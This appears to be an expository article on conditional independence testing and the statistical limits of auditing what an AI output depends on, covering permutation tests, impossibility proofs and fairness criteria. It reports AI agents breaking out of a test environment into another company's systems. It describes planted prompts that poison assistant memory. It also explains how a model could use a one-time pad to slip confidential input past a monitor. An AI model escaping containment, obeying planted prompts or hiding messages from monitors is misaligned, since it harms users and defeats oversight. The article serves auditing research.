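# Conditional independence testing and the limits of verifying what an AI output depends on

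## The monitor's question and the statistics it needs

Conditional independence testing uses statistical methods to check whether two quantities still carry information about each other when a third is held fixed. Geneticists use it to check whether a genetic variant helps predict a disease once the rest of the genome is known. The same methods apply to language models, which receive long inputs that may contain instructions, documents, stored memories and a user's question. A monitor (an auditor, a regulator or the company that runs the system) may need to know whether a particular part of that input affected the output.

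### Three questions in one form

Let O be the output, S the part of the input in question, and C everything the monitor holds fixed. The monitor's question is whether O is independent of S given C.

Suppose an assistant recommends a supplier, and a monitor wants to know whether a hidden instruction shaped the recommendation. Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies planting such instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prewritten prompt to remember the company as, for instance, a trusted source. The researchers counted 50 distinct prompts of this kind in 60 days of email traffic. The prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, so finding a planted line in an assistant's memory does not prove that the line changed any later answer. Here O is the recommendation, S is whether the planted line is present, and C is the user's question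 together with the rest of the prompt and memory.

A monitor might ask whether an applicant's gender affected a hiring decision. Here O is the decision, S is the applicant's gender, and C is the rest of the application plus the job description. Disputes about screening software have already reached court. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the software company Workday must answer claims about how its tools screened out applicants.

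In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents before it answers. The monitor's question is whether the answer came from the retrieved document or from the model's memory of its training data. Here O is the answer, S is the content of the document, and C is the user's question with any other instructions. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that agreement between the answer and the document doesn't show which source the model used, because a model whose training data overlapped with the document can produce matching text from memory alone. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced facts in the retrieved passages with false ones and asked again. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify kept the original fact, and so came from memory.

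An AI's answer should be independent of a hidden instruction or an applicant's gender, but it should vary with the contents of a retrieved document. Statistical tests are much better at establishing dependence than independence, so the second requirement is easier to verify than the first.

The user wants to know about one answer, but conditional independence is a property of a whole population of cases. A single log entry contains only one O, one S and one C, and provides no other cases for comparison.

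### What conditional independence means

O and S are conditionally independent given C if, for every value that C can take,

P(O, S | C) = P(O | C) × P(S | C).

The left side is the probability that a particular output and a particular S occur together, among cases that share the same C. The right side multiplies their separate probabilities among those cases. Dividing both sides by P(S | C) gives the equivalent form P(O | S, C) = P(O | C), which means that someone who already knows C learns nothing more about the output from S. Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, define bias as a violation of this condition. Their O is a model's summary of a speech, S is the speaker's gender or party group, and C is the speech. A summary is biased if it carries information about the speaker that the speech does not.

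An invented example shows why the condition matters. A screening model handles 1,000 applications for a job that calls for a licence.

| | Men invited | Women invited |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| No licence | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All applicants | 250 of 500 (50%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

Overall, the model invites men two and a half times as often as women, but it invites men and women at equal rates among applicants with a licence and among those without one. Of the 500 licence holders, 60% have an invitation, 20% are women, and 12% are women with an invitation, so the factorisation holds exactly (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). It fails in the whole pool, where 35% have an invitation and 50% are women, but 10% are women with an invitation rather than 17.5% (0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175). Gender and invitation are associated only because each is associated with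 the licence.

A dependence can also cancel out in the totals. A model that favours men for engineering posts and women for nursing posts by the same margin may show no overall gap between men and women.

The result therefore depends heavily on what C includes. *Why testing conditional independence is so hard?* gives the example of lending, where race and loan decisions may correlate across all borrowers but should not among borrowers of equal creditworthiness. Before running the test, the monitor has to judge whether it is fair to hold creditworthiness, or a licence, fixed.

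### Errors, level and power

The table is neater than real data, in which chance would make the rates for men and women differ slightly even if gender carried no extra information. A statistical test is a rule for deciding when a difference is too large for chance to be a good explanation.

The rule begins with a null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to refute. Here the null hypothesis is that O and S are conditionally independent given C. The monitor reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, such as the gap between two invitation rates. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. When it falls below a threshold, usually 5%, the monitor rejects the null hypothesis and reports a dependence. (The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way.)

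*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of error a test can make. A type I error is reporting a dependence that doesn't exist, and a type II error is failing to report one that does. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real dependence, or one minus the type II error rate. The level is the maximum allowed type I error rate, usually 5%.

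That ceiling has to hold however the null hypothesis happens to be true. For Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, a test has valid level α (alpha, the chosen ceiling) at a given sample size if

sup P(reject) ≤ α,

where "sup" means the worst case over every distribution of O, S and C that satisfies the null hypothesis. Some tests come with a weaker guarantee: for each such distribution, the error rate falls to α or below as the sample grows. The sample needed may differ from one distribution to the next, so at any given size, however large, some distributions may still produce too many false alarms.

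A valid level is easy to get if power does not matter. A monitor could ignore the logs, roll a twenty-sided die and report a dependence whenever it lands on one. The type I error rate and the power would both be exactly 5%. Shah and Peters proved that when C is continuous, no test that keeps its type I error rate at or below 5% for every null distribution can have power above 5%.

### Shuffling, and where it stops working

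When C is constant, a simple test keeps its level exactly. Suppose eight users ask an assistant the same question, and four of them have the planted instruction in the assistant's memory. Nothing else differs, so we only need to test ordinary independence between O and S. The assistant recommends the sponsor to all four users with the instruction and to none of the four without it. If the instruction made no difference, the labels "with" and "without" are arbitrary, and every way of assigning them to the eight answers was equally likely. There are 70 ways to choose which four answers are labelled "with", and only one gives a gap this large in the sponsor's favour, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

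This is a permutation test. For larger data sets nobody lists every arrangement. The monitor draws some number M of random shuffles of S, recomputes the statistic each time, and ranks the real value among the shuffled ones:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + M).

*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses this formula and explains why it is valid. If the null hypothesis is true, the real data set and its shuffled copies are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. With 999 shuffles, a p-value of 0.05 or less requires the real statistic to rank among the top 50 of 1,000, and under exchangeability the chance of that is at most 5%. The argument holds for distributions of any shape, at every sample size, and for any statistic the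 monitor picks in advance.

A failure to reject does not prove independence. Suppose instead that the assistant recommends the sponsor to three of the four users with the instruction and to one of the four without. Now 17 of the 70 arrangements give a gap at least as large, so the p-value is 0.24 and the monitor cannot reject. But even if the instruction triples the chance of a recommendation, from 25% to 75%, the test has only 10% power, because it rejects at the 5% level only when the result is four against none. More answers would make an effect of this size easier to detect, but with any finite number of logs, the monitor can still miss a dependence that is weak or rare enough.

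Shuffling fails once C varies. In the example of the 1,000 applications, gender carries no information beyond the licence. Shuffling the gender labels across the whole pool produces data sets with gaps between men and women of around 3 percentage points, while the real gap is 30 points. The permutation test therefore wrongly rejects with near certainty. Shuffling destroyed the link between gender and licence along with any link between gender and decision, so the shuffled copies are no longer exchangeable with the original.

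When C has few values, a well-known solution is to shuffle only within groups that share a value of C. The monitor shuffles gender among the 500 licence holders and, separately, among the other 500. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that within each group the null hypothesis is ordinary independence, so the original argument applies again.

The repair needs groups with more than one member. If C is a continuous measurement, each value occurs only once. Berrett and colleagues note that the same is true when C is made up of many features, even if every feature is discrete. A full job application or a long prompt is that kind of C. A group of one can't be rearranged, so every shuffle reproduces the original data, every statistic ties with the real one, and the formula gives (1 + M)/(1 + M) = 1. The test then never raises a false alarm, but only because it never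 detects anything.

One can instead put similar values of C into bins and shuffle within each bin, but independence at each exact value of C does not imply independence within a bin. For example, in a bin of applicants with five to ten years of experience, the men might average nine years and the women six. A model that scores experience alone will then invite more of the men, and the test will wrongly attribute the difference to gender. Narrower bins reduce this error but leave fewer cases to shuffle. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) studies shuffling among nearby values of C and notes that the method is no longer exact and that using it involves a trade-off.

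### Logs, queries and internals

How much this problem affects a monitor depends on what the monitor can access. In an observational audit, the monitor has only logs and cannot set S itself. If men and women sent in different applications, the logs contain no case of the same application under another gender, so the monitor must rely on statistical adjustment for C.

A monitor that can send queries is much better placed because it can repeat C itself. It keeps the application the same, changes the gender and runs the model again, which makes the audit interventional. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with identical résumés under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used the paired approach on a larger scale, with over 24,000 paired postings per model, for 14 models on race and 13 on gender. But sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast space of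 possible inputs, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns, and a provider may have updated the model since it gave the disputed answer.

A monitor with access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) and activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output) can examine the computation that leads from S to O. This is usually called white-box access. Related terms are used less consistently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and the retrieval store. *Expanding External Access* uses it for a partial view of the model's internals, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places logs in a separate "outside-the-box" category. It is safer to ask what a monitor can do than to rely on these labels.

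Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and the retrieval store, and can replay the incident through the components it controls. The model's provider can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs, so it has to rely on a substitute model and on probing the system's behaviour, and its conclusion is less certain.

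How much extra access helps an auditor depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their access to the audited model. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Extra queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the averages can be computed from the outputs. A second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Given only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the auditing network did no better than guessing, however many queries it had, but it improved when given the scores and layers behind those predictions.

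Outside investigators often don't get enough access to run even a paired test. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not change one part of its input and run it again.

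## What it means for an output to depend on an input

A monitor can look for associations in a model's logs or rerun the model with one part of its input changed. The two methods can disagree about whether the output depends on that part, even with unlimited data, because "depends on" has several meanings and they test different ones. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines each meaning by what must be true for an input not to matter. A monitor mainly needs three of them: statistical, interventional and functional dependence.

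### Three kinds of dependence

O depends statistically on S given C when O and S are not conditionally independent given C. Raskutti and colleagues measure this dependence by the conditional mutual information I(O; S | C), the average amount of information S provides about O beyond what C provides. It is zero exactly when there is no such dependence.

O depends interventionally on S if P(O | do(S = s)) differs between at least two values of s. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(S = s) means that someone outside the system sets S to s, whatever value it would otherwise have had.

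Setting S is not the same as observing it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain the difference by the distribution that C follows in each case. If C contains everything else that affects the output, then

P(O | do(S = s)) = Σ P(O | S = s, C = c) × P(c)

P(O | S = s) = Σ P(O | S = s, C = c) × P(c | s)

where Σ adds up over all values c. Setting S leaves C with its usual distribution, while observing S also tells us something about C. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, half the applicants hold a licence, so setting the gender either way gives an invitation rate of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. The logged rates are 50% for men and 20% for women because 80% of the men have a licence and only 20% of the women do.

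The first formula averages over C. A monitor can also hold C at one value and compare P(O | do(S = s), C = c) for different s, as a paired résumé test does. The two comparisons can give opposite answers.

Functional dependence involves no probabilities. A model computes its output as O = f(S, C, U), where U is everything else that affects the output, such as the random numbers used in sampling or an input that nobody logged. O depends functionally on S if, for at least one setting of C and U, changing S changes O. Raskutti and colleagues also define local versions of functional independence, in which f ignores S near one particular input or has a zero derivative with respect to S there. A model that ignores S everywhere passes both local checks, but passing them at one input doesn't show that the model ignores S at other inputs.

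If the output does not depend functionally on S, changing S alone does not change the output, so there is no interventional dependence. But statistical dependence can remain. Suppose a screening model does not use the gender field but favours certain first names, and the log leaves names out. Its decisions then carry information about gender beyond what is in C. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) notes that a rule with no functional dependence on S satisfies conditional independence, but the rule it considers has no inputs besides S and C, whereas a language model also has whatever it memorised in training.

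### When the text reveals the attribute

Suppose the rest of every application, C, makes the applicant's gender clear, for example by mentioning maternity leave or a men's football team. Once C is known, the gender field, S, has only one possible value, so P(O | S, C) = P(O | C) for any output O. A model could read the gender field, reject every woman, and still satisfy conditional independence. Changing the field and rerunning the model would expose the rule.

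Suppose the field is deleted, but the model infers gender from the text and still rejects women. With the text held fixed, the output does not depend on S under any of the three notions, because it is a function of C alone. The monitor could rewrite the application to describe a man, but that would change C.

Simnacher and colleagues point out that a model's summary is a function of the source text, the training data and sampling noise. If the training data and noise are independent of the text and its author, the summary is conditionally independent of the author's gender given the text, however heavily the model relies on gendered phrasing. Their test is therefore the wrong one for monitoring stereotypes triggered by the text itself.

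### The sign-flip example

Let S be a fair coin, +1 or −1, independent of the application text C. Let h(C) be a sign computed from the text, +1 for half of all applications and −1 for the other half. The output is

O = S × h(C).

We can read this as an extreme version of the earlier model that favoured men for engineering posts and women for nursing posts. S is a gender field that the auditor fills in at random (+1 for "male"), h(C) is +1 for engineering and −1 for nursing, and O = +1 is an invitation. The model invites every man and no woman for engineering, and every woman and no man for nursing.

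The output is h(C) when S is set to +1 and −h(C) when S is set to −1, and each of these equals +1 half the time. The output therefore has the same distribution for both values of S, and the average effect of S is zero. The gender field is irrelevant under Raskutti and colleagues' definition of causal relevance, which averages over everything except S.

If the rest of an application is held fixed, changing the field S always reverses the decision O. O therefore depends on S functionally, and interventionally once C is fixed. S alone provides no information about O, but once C is known, S provides one bit, which is enough to predict the decision perfectly. Statistical dependence given C is therefore as strong as it can be.

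Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) raise this problem in *Counterfactual Fairness* against any fairness rule based on average effects. Such a rule could be satisfied while half the individuals suffer strong discrimination and the other half benefit from it. Statistical tests can have the same weakness. The generalised covariance measure averages over C, as He and colleagues note, so the opposite effects cancel.

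### When the document and the model's memory agree

A user asks a model when a bridge opened. The retrieved document gives the year, and the model also remembers it from training. Either source alone would be enough for the right answer. If the monitor deletes only the document, the answer stays the same. It would also stay the same if a developer could erase only the memory, and it would change only if both were removed.

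Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough to produce it. A standard example is a prisoner shot by two marksmen at once, where either shot alone would have killed him. It would be odd to conclude that nothing killed him because he would have died without either one of the shots. It would be equally odd to conclude that an AI's answer had no source because removing any single input would leave the answer unchanged.

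Let S be whether the document is present. For this question, O is the same with or without the document, so there is no statistical dependence in the logs, and deleting the document reveals no interventional dependence. O still functionally depends on S if the definition's "everything else" includes the memory, because the document would affect O if the memory were missing.

Deletion therefore cannot distinguish a model that used the document from one that ignored it. Replacing the year with a false one, as Abbas and colleagues did with facts in their passages, gives more information because the document then conflicts with the model's memory. But this shows only which source the model follows in a conflict. A model that follows the document then might still answer from memory when the two agree.

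Attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, meet the same difficulty. Janzing and colleagues consider two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and a model that copies the first and ignores the second. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. A method that fills in missing inputs from their observed association with the others credits each input with 1/4, even though the model ignores the second. A method that breaks the association, as an intervention would, credits the first input with the whole 1/2. Conditional independence tests make the opposite error. Once either input is known, the other adds no information about the output, so a monitor who tests each input conditional on the other would conclude that the output depends on neither, even though the first determines it.

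### A hidden random sign

Now replace h(C) in the sign-flip example with a sign K that the monitor never sees. K is a fair coin, independent of S and C, and the model draws a new one for each case:

O = S × K.

The output is +1 half the time whatever the values of S and C, even when the monitor sets S. A model that ignores S and outputs K alone would produce the same logs and experimental results. No amount of data on O, S and C would let the monitor distinguish the two models, even though in one of them changing S reverses every output.

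If K is only noise, this may not matter, because an applicant whose decision depends on a coin toss has the same chance whichever gender is entered. But cryptographers use the same arrangement, called a one-time pad, to send secret messages. Anyone who knows K can multiply it by O to recover S exactly, because K × K = 1. If a model and a recipient shared a secret list of signs, the model's outputs could carry a confidential input to the recipient while looking random to everyone else.

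The example differs from the sign-flip only in what the monitor can see. If K comes from the random number generator used in sampling, a monitor who can fix the generator's seed can run the model with both values of S and see the output reverse.

### Fairness criteria as independence statements

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have argued over the same distinctions for a decade, with S as a protected attribute such as race or gender. Several of their criteria are statements about independence:

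- Demographic parity: P(O | S) = P(O). Every group receives each decision at the same rate.
- Equalised odds: P(O | S, Y) = P(O | Y), where Y is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays.
- Conditional parity: P(O | S, C) = P(O | C), for whatever C the auditor chooses. Demographic parity is the case where C is empty, and equalised odds the case where C is Y.

The choice of what to condition on can reverse the apparent direction of a bias. Ritov and colleagues recall that in 1973 the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, the data showed a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to the more competitive departments.

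In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds because they found demographic parity both too weak and too strict. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by lending to reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in the other, as long as it lends to both groups at the same rate. If repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect prediction of who will repay, which equalised odds always allows.

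Hardt and colleagues also showed that criteria based only on score, group and repayment cannot always distinguish a lender who profiles by group from one who looks at wealth. In one of their scenarios, the lender's best score adds the borrower's group to a measure of financial activity. In another, the best score is the borrower's wealth, which differs between the groups. They chose the probabilities so that score, group and repayment have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so any such criterion must give the same result for both lenders.

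Conditional parity requires choosing C, the attributes to condition on. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, warns that a decision maker can game the criterion by choosing convenient attributes, and recommends leaving the choice to domain experts or legal officers. Ritov and colleagues give the example of American car insurers that charge more in mostly minority neighbourhoods. In segregated areas a postcode is a good proxy for race, so conditioning on postcode permits the price difference that critics object to.

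### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a decision about an individual counterfactually fair if its distribution would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. To check this, an auditor needs a causal model of how group membership affects everything else about the person. The auditor uses the model to infer the person's unobserved background from the available data, changes the group, and works out which application and decision would have followed.

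One of their examples is car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. In an invented numerical version, S is 1 for that group and 0 for the other, U is aggressiveness, and C = S + U is the preference for red. An insurer that charges C − S, which equals U, charges for aggressiveness alone. A driver with S = 1 and U = 4 has C = 5 and pays 4. If the same driver had belonged to the other group, C would have been 4 and the price would still have been 4.

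This insurer would fail a paired audit, because changing S to 0 while keeping C at 5 raises the price to 5. An insurer that ignores S and charges C would pass, even though it charges this driver 5 instead of 4 because of the driver's group. An auditor who holds the rest of the application fixed learns whether the model uses the field, but may draw the wrong conclusion about whether the model treats the person fairly.

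Some researchers have tried to avoid the causal model. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent. One direction of this equivalence holds in simple settings. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that without confounding (hidden common causes), counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the admissions example. According to *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023), whether counterfactual fairness coincides with a given group criterion depends on the causal structure behind the data.

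Demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows this with a score that measures each applicant against the average and spread of their own group. If the measurement follows a bell curve in both groups, the scores have the same distribution in each, so demographic parity holds. But counterfactual fairness requires that each person would get the same score in either group. Whether they would depends on the correlation between the measurement a person has and the one they would have had in the other group. Nobody has both measurements, so we can't learn this correlation from logs or experiments.

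Silva reports that the statistician Philip Dawid calls such assumptions metaphysical, because no experiment could refute some of what they imply. Kusner and colleagues concede that the assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, but reply that anyone who claims that no opposite effects cancel out in an average is also making a counterfactual claim. Dawid's objection is much weaker for a program than for a person. A monitor with the saved model and its random seed can run the model on both inputs and compare the outputs, but nobody can find out what an applicant would have written if they had lived as a member of another group.

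### Which dependence an audit should target

Statistical dependence given C can be defined from logs alone, and a test for it can limit the rate of false alarms when its assumptions hold. This is why Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, define the importance of a concept to an image classifier through conditional independence. Simnacher and colleagues add that the monitor needs no reference answer and no altered copy of the text. Conditional dependence is the right target when the concern is leakage, meaning that the output reveals something C does not, by whatever route, but it is a poor target when the concern is whether the model used an input. In Teneggi and Sulam's example, the prediction "dog" may be associated with a stick in the picture and yet be independent of the stick once the tail and paws are known. The classifier could still have relied on the stick.

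Interventions are better than observational methods for finding out which inputs a model uses. Janzing and colleagues separate an attribute of a person in the world from the value entered into a program. The entered values cause the output regardless of how the attributes affect one another in the world, so a monitor can study the effects of those values without further causal knowledge. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared the two approaches on a model of loan defaults. Changing the features that an interventional method ranked highest lowered an applicant's predicted risk far more than changing those chosen by an observational method.

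The difficulty is deciding what to change and what to keep. Ritov and colleagues cite a 1996 judgment in which the court asked whether an employer would have acted the same had the employee been of another race or sex and everything else been equal. They then imagine changing a gay woman into a man, which also requires changing either her orientation or the sex of the people she is attracted to. Editing a résumé requires similar, smaller choices, and a careless edit can produce an application unlike any the model would receive in use.

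Functional independence would give the strongest guarantee about the model itself, because it covers every input, including rare ones that no log contains. As a requirement it is often too strict, since a hidden instruction that changes one comma in one answer out of a billion violates it, and few monitors would care about that change. A developer can also meet the requirement without removing gender's influence, by deleting the gender field and keeping other fields that correlate with it. Kusner and colleagues tested predictions made without race and sex, using data on 21,790 law students. In the causal model they assumed, the predictions still shifted when they changed a student's race.

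The most useful test for a planted instruction is usually to run the same prompt with and without it, and to repeat this over many prompts without averaging the results into one number. A retrieved document needs two tests, one that deletes it and one that alters its content. For a protected attribute, the monitor has to specify whether the concern is the field itself, proxies for it in the text, or the applicant's overall treatment, because a model can pass on one and fail on another.

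| Case | Statistical dependence given C | Interventional, averaged over C | Interventional, C fixed | Functional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads a gender field; the text also reveals gender | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model infers gender from the text; there is no field | No | Only if the text changes too | No | No |
| Model ignores the gender field but reads a name missing from the log | Yes | No | No | No |
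| Sign-flip, O = S × h(C) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Document and memory agree; S is the document's presence | No | No | No | Yes, where memory lacks the answer |
| Hidden random sign, O = S × K | No | No | No | Yes |

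## The theorem that no valid test has power

A monitor who has only logs can test only for statistical dependence given C. When C is continuous, even that is impossible without assumptions about how the data were generated. Shah and Peters proved this, and they credit the conjecture to the machine learning researcher Arthur Gretton. Bernhard Schölkopf, also a machine learning researcher, had raised the problem in talks by 2013.

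### The statement

Suppose a log holds n records, each drawn independently from the same distribution of O, S and C. Suppose also that this distribution has a density, which means that its probability is spread out and not piled up on single points or curves. Take any test for which

P(reject) ≤ α

under every such distribution that makes O and S conditionally independent given C. Then P(reject) ≤ α under every such distribution that makes them dependent, too. At the 5% level, then, no valid test has more power than the twenty-sided die.

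The theorem also has a form that applies to any test, valid or not. If Q is a distribution with a real dependence, then

P(reject under Q) ≤ sup P(reject under P),

where the worst case on the right runs over all null distributions P. A test that detects some particular dependence 90% of the time therefore has null distributions on which it raises false alarms 90% of the time, or as close to that as we like.

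The theorem holds for every n, so a longer log doesn't help. It still holds if O, S and C all stay within fixed bounds, which in many other problems is enough to make averages behave well. And only C has to be continuous. Shah and Peters point out that their proof also works when O and S are discrete, so the theorem covers a yes-or-no hiring decision and a two-valued gender field as soon as C includes a continuous measurement. (If C takes only a few values, shuffling within groups still works.)

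### The thirtieth decimal

He and colleagues give an example of a null distribution that almost anyone would mistake for conditional dependence. C and two noise terms are independent standard normal variables. D is the thirtieth decimal digit of C, O is D plus the first noise term, and S is D plus the second.

The digit D ranges from 0 to 9 while the noise is typically about 1 in size, so O and S rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.89. D is part of C, so anyone who knows C exactly also knows D, and the only variation left in O and S is independent noise. The null hypothesis is therefore true. But the first few decimals of C contain no information about D, so a monitor would see two strongly related variables and a third that looks irrelevant, and any ordinary test would falsely report a dependence.

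Now let D be a random digit that has nothing to do with C. The dependence is now real, but a log that records C to 29 decimals looks the same in both cases, so a test that detects the real dependence must also raise a false alarm in the earlier case. A monitor who suspected the thirtieth decimal could check it, but the digit might equally have been the thirty-first or the thousandth. The theorem only requires that, for whichever test the monitor chooses, there is some null distribution on which it fails.

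### The proof

The proof generalizes this trick. Suppose a test has valid level α but rejects with probability β > α under a distribution Q in which O and S are dependent given C. Shah and Peters construct a null distribution under which the test also rejects with probability greater than α, which contradicts its validity.

They first write O, S and C in binary and cut each expansion off after r digits. They then hide S inside C by appending the digits of S to C. With r = 3, for example, S = 0.101 and C = 0.011 give a new C of 0.011101, where the first three digits are those of the old C and the last three are those of S.

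The resulting distribution has no density yet, because its values lie on a grid. The proof therefore adds a little random noise to each variable, smaller than the last digit in use. The noise in C is small enough that the digits of S hidden there can still be read. Once the new C is known, the only unknown part of the new S is its noise, which is unrelated to anything else. O therefore gives no further information about S, and conditional independence holds exactly. With fifty digits instead of three, no value in the log has changed by as much as a trillionth.

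Whether the test rejects the altered log depends on the test's rejection region, the set of all logs on which it rejects. Suppose this region is a finite collection of boxes, as it would be for a rule built from finitely many thresholds. A log inside a box, and not on its edge, stays inside after a small enough nudge. The test then rejects almost as often under the new null distribution as it did under Q, so its rejection probability is still above α.

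A more refined test could guard against this trick by rejecting as before except when the late digits of C encode S. Its rejection region is then a collection of boxes with many tiny holes, and the null distribution we just built lies entirely in the holes.

Shah and Peters get around this by using a huge number of codes. The hidden digits of S form a number with K possible values. They add a random shift to that number, wrapping round at K, and write a label in front that identifies the shift, so that a reader with the codebook can undo it. There are K! ways to assign K labels to K shifts (K! is K × (K − 1) × … × 1), and each gives a different null distribution. A log of n records with n different shifts is compatible with only a fraction (K − n)!/K! of the codebooks. For K = 1,024 and just three records, that is about one in a billion. Because the codebooks overlap so little, holes with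 a tiny total volume can't catch most of the probability under all of them. At least one codebook gives a null distribution that mostly misses the holes, and under that one the test rejects too often. (The full proof divides the surplus β − α into seven equal parts and shows that the approximations together cost less than seven.)

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* has a much shorter proof, which it credits to Kim and colleagues. Draw a very long list of M records from Q, and then draw the n records of the log at random from that list. Since C is continuous, no value of C occurs twice in the list, so within the list C determines both O and S. Conditional independence holds trivially, and a valid test must reject at most α of the time. But if M is large, the n draws almost never hit the same record twice, and the log is then just like an ordinary sample from Q. The power against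 Q is therefore at most

α + n(n − 1)/(2M).

With 1,000 records and a list of a billion, a 5% test has at most 5.05% power, and the list's length M can be as large as we like. The drawback of this shorter proof is that it requires the test to be valid even for distributions whose values all come from a finite list. The longer proof shows that excluding those distributions, as a monitor reasonably might, doesn't help.

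### Far from every null distribution, and still untestable

In an older result of this kind, Bahadur and Savage showed in 1956 that no valid test can tell whether a distribution has mean zero without further assumptions. If a distribution has mean 1, adding a one-in-a-billion chance of a value near minus a billion brings the mean to about zero, but hardly any sample will show the difference. For any distribution with a nonzero mean, we can similarly construct a distribution with mean zero that is as close to it as we like.

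Closeness here means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Shah and Peters show that conditional independence is different because a distribution that violates it need not be close to any null distribution. In their example, C is uniform between −1 and 1 and unrelated to the rest, while O and S are uniform except that they always have the same sign. Every null distribution on the same range is at least 1/24 away from this one.

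The argument is short. Let P be a null distribution at distance δ from the example Q, and let f(C) and g(C) be the averages of O and S given C under P. Consider the product

T = (O − f(C)) × (S − g(C)).

T averages zero under P because of conditional independence. Under Q, C is unrelated to O and S, which both average zero, so the average of T is the average of O × S, which is 1/4, plus the average of f(C) × g(C). The average of f(C) × g(C) under Q is within 2δ of its average under P, which equals the average of O × S under P, and that is within 2δ of 1/4. The average of f(C) × g(C) under Q is therefore at least 1/4 − 4δ, and T averages at least 1/2 − 4δ. But T lies between −4 and 4, so its averages under P and Q can differ by at most 8δ. Therefore 1/2 − 4δ ≤ 8δ, or δ ≥ 1/24.

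Steffen Lauritzen proved in 2024 that conditionally independent distributions can't converge in total variation to a conditionally dependent one, so every alternative is a positive distance from the null hypothesis.

*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) uses a construction that helps show how a distribution can be that far from every null distribution and still be impossible to detect. In a simplified version, C is a test score between 0 and 1, and its range is divided into a large even number of equal stripes. Every applicant in an odd stripe is a man who gets an invitation, and every applicant in an even stripe is a woman who gets a rejection. The score determines both gender and decision, so the two are conditionally independent given the score. At a second company, the score is ignored and a fair coin toss determines each case, with heads producing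 a man with an invitation and tails a woman with a rejection. There, gender predicts the decision perfectly even when the score is known.

The total variation distance between these two cases is 1/2, however thin the stripes are. The event "men in odd stripes, women in even ones" has probability 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. A monitor who knew the number of stripes could tell the cases apart with ten records, since a coin would match the pattern ten times in a row with probability only 1/1,024. But the event that separates the cases changes with the number of stripes, and a test has to fix its rejection region in advance. For any fixed region and any sample size n, data from sufficiently thin stripes fall in the region with nearly the same probability as data from coin tosses.

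The same result can be explained with mixtures, where someone picks a null distribution at random and then draws the whole log from it. A test that keeps its level on each null distribution must also keep it on any mixture of them. Shah and Peters note that these mixtures can come arbitrarily close to the alternative, even though no single null distribution comes close.

### Three kinds of guarantee

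Many tests used in practice guarantee their level only as n grows. This guarantee has two versions, which differ in whether one takes the worst case before or after letting n grow.

| Guarantee | What it requires | What it permits when C is continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-sample level | At every n, the worst false alarm rate over all null distributions is at most α | Power of at most α against every dependence |
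| Uniform asymptotic level | As n grows, that worst rate falls to α or below | Limiting power of at most α against every dependence |
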